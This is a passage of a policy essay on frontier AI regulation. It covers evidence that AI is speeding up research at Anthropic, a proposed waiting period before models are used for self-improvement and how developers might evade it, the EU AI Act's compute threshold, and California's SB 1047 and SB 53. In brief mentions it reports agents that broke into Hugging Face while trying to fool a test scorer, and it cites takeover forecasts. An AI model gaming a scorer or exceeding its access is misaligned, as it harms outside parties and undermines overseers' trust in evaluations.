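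In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours", because it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it got three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. The measure has therefore become least informative for the models that matter most to a regulator.

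Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may be inaccurate about how much of the work was theirs. If that bias stayed the same, the rise would be real even though the level would be wrong. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes, since Claude may lead the easy parts while people remain stuck on the hard ones.

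Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder parts of AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. But unlike METR's horizon and Anthropic's index, the study tests whether a model can produce research that an expert would accept.

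### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, using scores for unreleased models, computing records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

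The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

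*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

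Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the whole company need not be 12 times as fast. Suppose that half of research time is spent coding, that AI makes coding 12 times faster, and that the other half, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The whole project would then go only 1.85 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would only double its speed. The even split is invented, but this kind of bottleneck could affect any attempt to infer research progress from code, such as the one by METR's Thomas Kwa. One commenter on his estimate reported testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

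METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within a year, though it was not confident of this. It also heard that people still direct the research and AI mainly assists them. The evidence shows substantial acceleration at one company, but not yet a system that improves itself.

Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously in a public report in August, acknowledging a considerable gain in research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean a wider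 gap.

The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when it needs stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its evidence. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up considerably before AI could do all of it.

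Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a poor reason to withhold them from a government body that can keep them confidential. A reporting duty could require every large developer to give officials the same measurements, unredacted. Officials would also learn whether other companies are accelerating as Anthropic is, which METR's investigation could not establish.

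### Progress during an 18-month delay

Supporters of early regulation argue that a law will arrive too late if it has to wait for conclusive evidence. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task a model can complete doubles around every four months. At that rate, it would double four and a half times in 18 months, so by the time a law with an 18-month delay took effect, models could complete tasks about 23 times as long.

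Small disagreements about the doubling time lead to very different forecasts. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would make tasks only about six times as long in 18 months. Starting from 16 hours, tasks would reach 95 hours (between two and three working weeks) on this slower trend and 362 hours (about nine working weeks) on the faster one. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was faster still, at 89 days, which would imply growth of about 71-fold.

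A task 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous or as valuable, and a model that succeeds half the time may need so much supervision that it saves little work. The trend may also change. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than expected, and that models might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Automated research could instead shorten the doubling time. The calculation also starts from a value at the limit of what METR can measure.

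Still, even on the slower trend, a statute that names particular tests or abilities would go out of date. A duty to report the pace of research would avoid this problem because it does not depend on predicting what models will be able to do. Waiting also has some value, since after 18 months legislators would know whether the present acceleration had lasted.

Forecasts differ even more than the trends. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. After METR's November report, thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the odds of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 were somewhat less than even. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six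 to 12 months. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Other forecasters give much later dates, though they are usually predicting something broader. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 for AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. A model could automate AI research well before meeting that standard, so Clark and the panel could both be right. The institute thinks its median expert is underestimating progress. Neither group's dates are reliable enough to set the start date of a law, but a substantial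 chance of automated research by 2028 is a reason to start writing one.

### A 60- to 90-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period to address the speed of self-improvement, as one of five principles for legislation. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

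Anthropic is trying a shorter wait than the 90 days Amodei recommends. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety research is exempt. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. This difference supports his case for a law, because a company that waits 90 days alone gives its rivals a head start.

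During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 2.2 times as fast as people working without AI, and its predecessor makes it twice as fast. In 60 days with the older model, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 132. It could do the missing 12 days' worth in less than a week with the new model, so the wait delays research very little. The delay is longer if each new model is much better than the last, which is when a limit on self-improvement would be most useful.

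Gould and Bostock estimated the total effect with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These results depend on a highly speculative model, but they fit the simple arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), mathematician Olle Häggström makes the more generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait. He calculates that 14-day waits for six generations of models would add up to 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but by these estimates his rule would do so only if developers stopped all capability research during each wait, which he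 does not propose.

The wait could still be useful if people spent it studying the new model. Anthropic says that delaying its next pretraining run let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This is the company's own count and does not measure their severity, but it suggests that a delay can be put to use. Studying a model that can recognise tests is harder, and 60 days may not be enough. A law could require the developer to complete specified tests before the wait ends, so that the model would not qualify just because the time had passed.

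### Checking the rule and getting round it

An inspector could check the basic rule by comparing the date training ended with records of which model each research team used. Anthropic gave METR data on agent spending, computing and code contributions, so at least some of the necessary records exist. Independent evaluators working inside the company could sample research jobs and interview staff. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research process they have automated. These reports would help an inspector decide where to look.

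Interpreting the records would be harder. Amodei accepts that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities, from making calculations on chips more efficient to building a successor without people. Anthropic's engineers use Claude for most of their code. If the new model repairs the software that schedules training runs, it may speed up research without anyone calling the work research. A company could also describe a project as safety work when it improves capabilities too. For example, a better way to detect a model's mistakes might do both.

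Developers could also get around the rule through its definition of a covered model. They could use an unfinished version before training officially ends, or release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last. They could have the new model write training material for an older one, then use the older one for research. A good rule would count time from when any version passes a set level of capability, add up successive upgrades, and cover the new model's output as well as the model itself. METR had difficulty measuring Anthropic's progress, which suggests that companies and officials would often disagree about when a model had passed that level.

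Anthropic's recent schedule shows how much the rule might constrain a company. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that METR discussed. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. If all three had counted as significant advances, a 90-day wait would have kept Anthropic from using the first for capability research until about October. By then the second was finished and the third was finished or nearly so, so the company would have been working with a model about one or two behind its best. With a 14-day wait, it could have used the first by mid-August at the latest.

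### Too weak or too strong

Many critics who share Amodei's fears think his proposal is far too weak. Häggström wants the companies to stop. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would prevent progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval might only make dangerous work look safe. Their colleague Eli Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, would instead limit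 the growth of capabilities.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay applied only in the United States, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. The lead might shrink by less, since Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too. But a longer American delay without an international agreement could eliminate the lead, which is why Lifland considers international coordination necessary for the many years of delay he wants.

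Other opponents think the proposal gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei devotes pages to keeping AI under control but none to the officials who could stop it. He also expects rules that only the largest companies can afford to help those companies keep out rivals, according to Freedom Bunker. This concern is weaker, because a waiting period costs much less to comply with than a full licensing review, and a start-up that builds products on existing models would not have to wait at all. His concern about officials is stronger, because an agency that can extend the wait "substantially" could effectively turn it into a ban. Congress could partly address this by setting a maximum extension, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and letting developers appeal to a court.

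## The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union (EU) already has binding rules of the kind that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, as Montgomery recommended to the Senate, and also the general-purpose models behind them. The EU has put off the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules on models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

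### How the Act selects models

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk". Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In principle, then, the EU has a capability threshold and uses compute to decide quickly which models have probably crossed it.

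The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's preamble, developers should know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because large training runs take considerable planning.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the extra duties end only when the developer learns that the Commission has accepted the argument.

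The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The power to designate matters most for a small model that turns out to be dangerous. Its developer should report it regardless of its compute, but with no number to check, the developer can easily conclude that the model doesn't qualify.

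Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities. They lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk, so a developer above the compute threshold can't avoid the paperwork by publishing the weights.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate the original compute for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the strict duties.

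### What the developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Unless the open-source exemption applies, the developer must also document the model and provide information about it to companies that build on it. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

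artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

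The risks include cyberattack, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

A developer has to tell the Commission about its model but does not need approval to release it, which is closer to the registration that Altman mentioned in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code is easier to revise than the Act, which avoids some of the trouble with writing particular tests into a statute.

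### The calculation for two models from 2024

A standard approximation gives a model's training compute:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token in the training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

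6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold. Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and these active parameters are the ones that count:

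6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the threshold. Mistakenly calculating it from the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations and put DeepSeek-V3 above Llama.

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute, yet it did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Both models are from 2024 and well behind today's best, but the comparison shows that compute is only a loose guide to ability. To apply the strict duties to both, the Commission would have to designate DeepSeek-V3. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the EU market before August 2025.

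The rule on modification is generous. A company could use up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to alter Llama 3.1 405B without becoming responsible for it as a developer, which is nearly four times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Training away an open-weight model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that compute. The rule protects the many companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it leaves the removal of safeguards to other laws.

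### Is compute a good trigger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best case for a compute threshold. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. An outsider can check the estimate against hardware records. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe this hardware-based method and another based on the model's architecture.

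Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity on average. It will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run will cost about $14 million. These figures are invented but realistic. Most small developers can't afford such a run and so stay below the threshold, but a well-funded start-up could cross it.

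Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then testing what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. The Act roughly follows this approach, because developers of models above its compute threshold must evaluate them and then reduce the risks they find.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One reason is that training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability level fell to a third each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement would eventually let developers reach today's dangerous abilities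 with compute below the threshold.

Developers can also add ability in ways that use little training compute. One is to have the model reason at length before it answers. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning with DeepSeek-V3 takes roughly 7 × 10^14 operations, at about two per active parameter per token. That is negligible beside the compute used in training, and the threshold does not count it because it happens when someone uses the model. Another is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a stronger one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 percent of the threshold, even if a frontier model generated much of the text. A regulator could also count the compute the frontier model used, but a developer that had used a rival's model might not know that figure.

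Newer models don't always take more compute to train than older ones. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason. Both models probably exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but a threshold set between them would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

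These objections are stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it as a first filter. The models that caused the most concern in 2026, such as Mythos Preview and Astra, were almost certainly trained with far more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though their developers do not publish the figures. Missing an efficient model is a more serious problem for the future, which makes the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold important. Some American laws add a revenue test, which identifies rich companies whether or not their models are dangerous.

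### The Commission has not moved the line

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In 2024, only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

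France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change. The text in force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, kept the threshold at 10^25, and it does not appear to have changed since.

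The threshold now covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 405B from the strict duties, which would do little harm because people can already download better models. It would also exempt a model trained with the same compute in 2026, and that model could be far more dangerous.

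The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is part of the difficulty. In 2024 the Commission explained that the group of covered models could change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. That makes sense if society does adapt, but a model that can break into a hospital's network is no less dangerous to the hospital because a better model has come out. The Commission would do better to raise the threshold only when tests show that models just above it lack the dangerous abilities, and to designate any model below it that has them.

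### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The lag may differ for particular skills, but an overall gap this short supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that holding back a closed model only delays the spread of its abilities.

Open-weight developers above the threshold have the same duties as OpenAI, so if they all complied, dangerous abilities might take longer to spread. But the Commission can act only against models on the EU market. Even if it barred a Chinese model from Europe, a criminal could still get it from a server elsewhere. A developer as efficient as DeepSeek might also stay below the threshold.

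The rules mostly delay deliberate misuse, and the value of that delay depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, it can give defenders a useful head start with every new generation of models. Four months is worth much less against biological weapons, because nobody can make a population immune to an unknown virus in that time. There, a delay helps mainly if governments use it to set up other defences, such as screening every buyer's orders for synthetic DNA.

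The lag is irrelevant to accidents inside an AI company. If OpenAI had isolated its cyber tests properly, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face in July, regardless of what open-weight models could do by November. Rapid imitation therefore weakens the case for holding back a model's release much more than it weakens the case for requiring developers to secure their tests and report incidents.

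### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with no sales. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

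Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt a company more than a fine. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which could bring it information about internal work that outsiders don't see.

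The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

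Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies concerned safety and security. If Mondaq is right, the larger set of requests concerned copyright and transparency. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

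The Commission spoke more sternly as more became known about the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules so far.

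The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that placed the breach in a "murky area" because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is compatible with the exemption if the duties cover the development of models that a company goes on to sell. But OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. The Commission would have a clearer case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which was already on public sale.

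The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap slightly. They count a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. That might cover an unreleased Claude model that writes much of the code for Anthropic's products, but it is harder to apply to a model that is still being tested. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

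Even where the law is clear, the AI Office has few people to apply it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. If 40 models passed the threshold, that would be about one person per model, whereas a METR team needed 11 weeks to examine the pace of research at Anthropic alone. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

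## California's two bills and the laws modelled on the second

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the EU's AI Office now oversees, all have their headquarters in California. The state legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models, both written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to explain publicly what precautions they take.

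### The two texts compared

The comparison below follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the text of the later law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP that costs more than $100 million | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
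| Harms | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model commits with limited human oversight; comparable harms | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with such a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
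| Main duties | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, hire an auditor every year, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
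| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, with a new Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations | Attorney General, with the Office of Emergency Services to receive reports |

SB 1047 would have let developers judge for themselves whether a model's risk was unreasonable, without needing an agency's approval to release it. The Attorney General could have challenged that judgment in court. This would have given the state less power than the licensing Altman requested in 2023, but SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer could publish an accurate report that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed it.

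The penalties differ almost as much. If the computing power for a model cost $500 million, a first violation of SB 1047 that harmed someone could have cost the developer up to $50 million, and a later one up to $150 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company it can fine.

The bills also differ in how their definitions of harm treat hackers. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. An attack in which a model took down a power grid after one high-level instruction would probably qualify, but the same attack would fall outside the definition if a gang supervised the model throughout, however great the damage. This is a strange omission for a law about catastrophic risk,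 since hackers using a model as a tool are among the main dangers.

### Does SB 53 answer the veto?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill would burden harmless activity, because it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

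His first point is sound, for the same reasons that compute is a loose measure of ability in the European rules. The second is weaker, because SB 1047 required developers to assess what a model could do, and a model that can attack a power grid still has that ability when it is used for harmless tasks. Rules based on the setting in which a model is used also do little about attackers, because they choose the setting.

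SB 53 doesn't fix the problem Newsom identified. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold, replaces the cost test with a revenue test, and has no test for the setting in which a model is used. A small specialised model falls outside it, as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. The legislature concedes in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

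Newsom had also called for a law that could adapt, but SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027, although the $100 million cost test would have stayed. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to make them.

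SB 53 did reduce the burden on developers whose harmless models meet the trigger. Under SB 1047, they would have had to pay for audits and risk a lawsuit over the model's release. Under SB 53, they mostly have to publish documents, many of which large companies already published voluntarily. This makes a crude trigger easier to defend against the charge of overreach, but it doesn't address the models that the trigger misses. The industry's influence may explain the change as well as Newsom's reasoning does. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and lobbying weakened SB 53 too, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

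### "Trust but verify"

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 was not based on empirical evidence. After vetoing it, he convened a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group consulted more than 60 experts and published its 53-page report on 17 June 2025.

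The group called its approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in November 2026, gives the fullest explanation of the idea. It starts from the problem that a government may lock in rules that don't work if it acts too early, and may leave people exposed if it waits. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the claims, and legislators use the findings to write better laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic gave much the same reason for preferring transparency.

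The group's evidence on biological threats looks weaker now than it did then. TIME reports that the group cited o3's high score on virology questions and new evidence that AI was close to letting novices create biological threats. The laboratory trial that began that summer found no clear uplift. The group's warning about AI systems that exploit loopholes to reach their goals has held up much better, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer.

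SB 53 put the "trust" half of the idea into law mainly through published frameworks. Suppose a large developer's framework says it will not release a model that passes a certain biology test unless it has added filters. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can now seek a penalty if the developer breaks that promise. But the developer may also drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still reword a threshold, as it did with CB-2, but the change would be public.

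A framework has to cover ten topics, including the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal deployment. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. With every new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but it has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

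SB 53 kept much less of the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, leaving that to journalists, whistleblowers and an Attorney General who suspects a violation. It quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough". SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit, with access to unredacted documents. An auditor could compare a company's test records with its public claims, as METR did at Anthropic.

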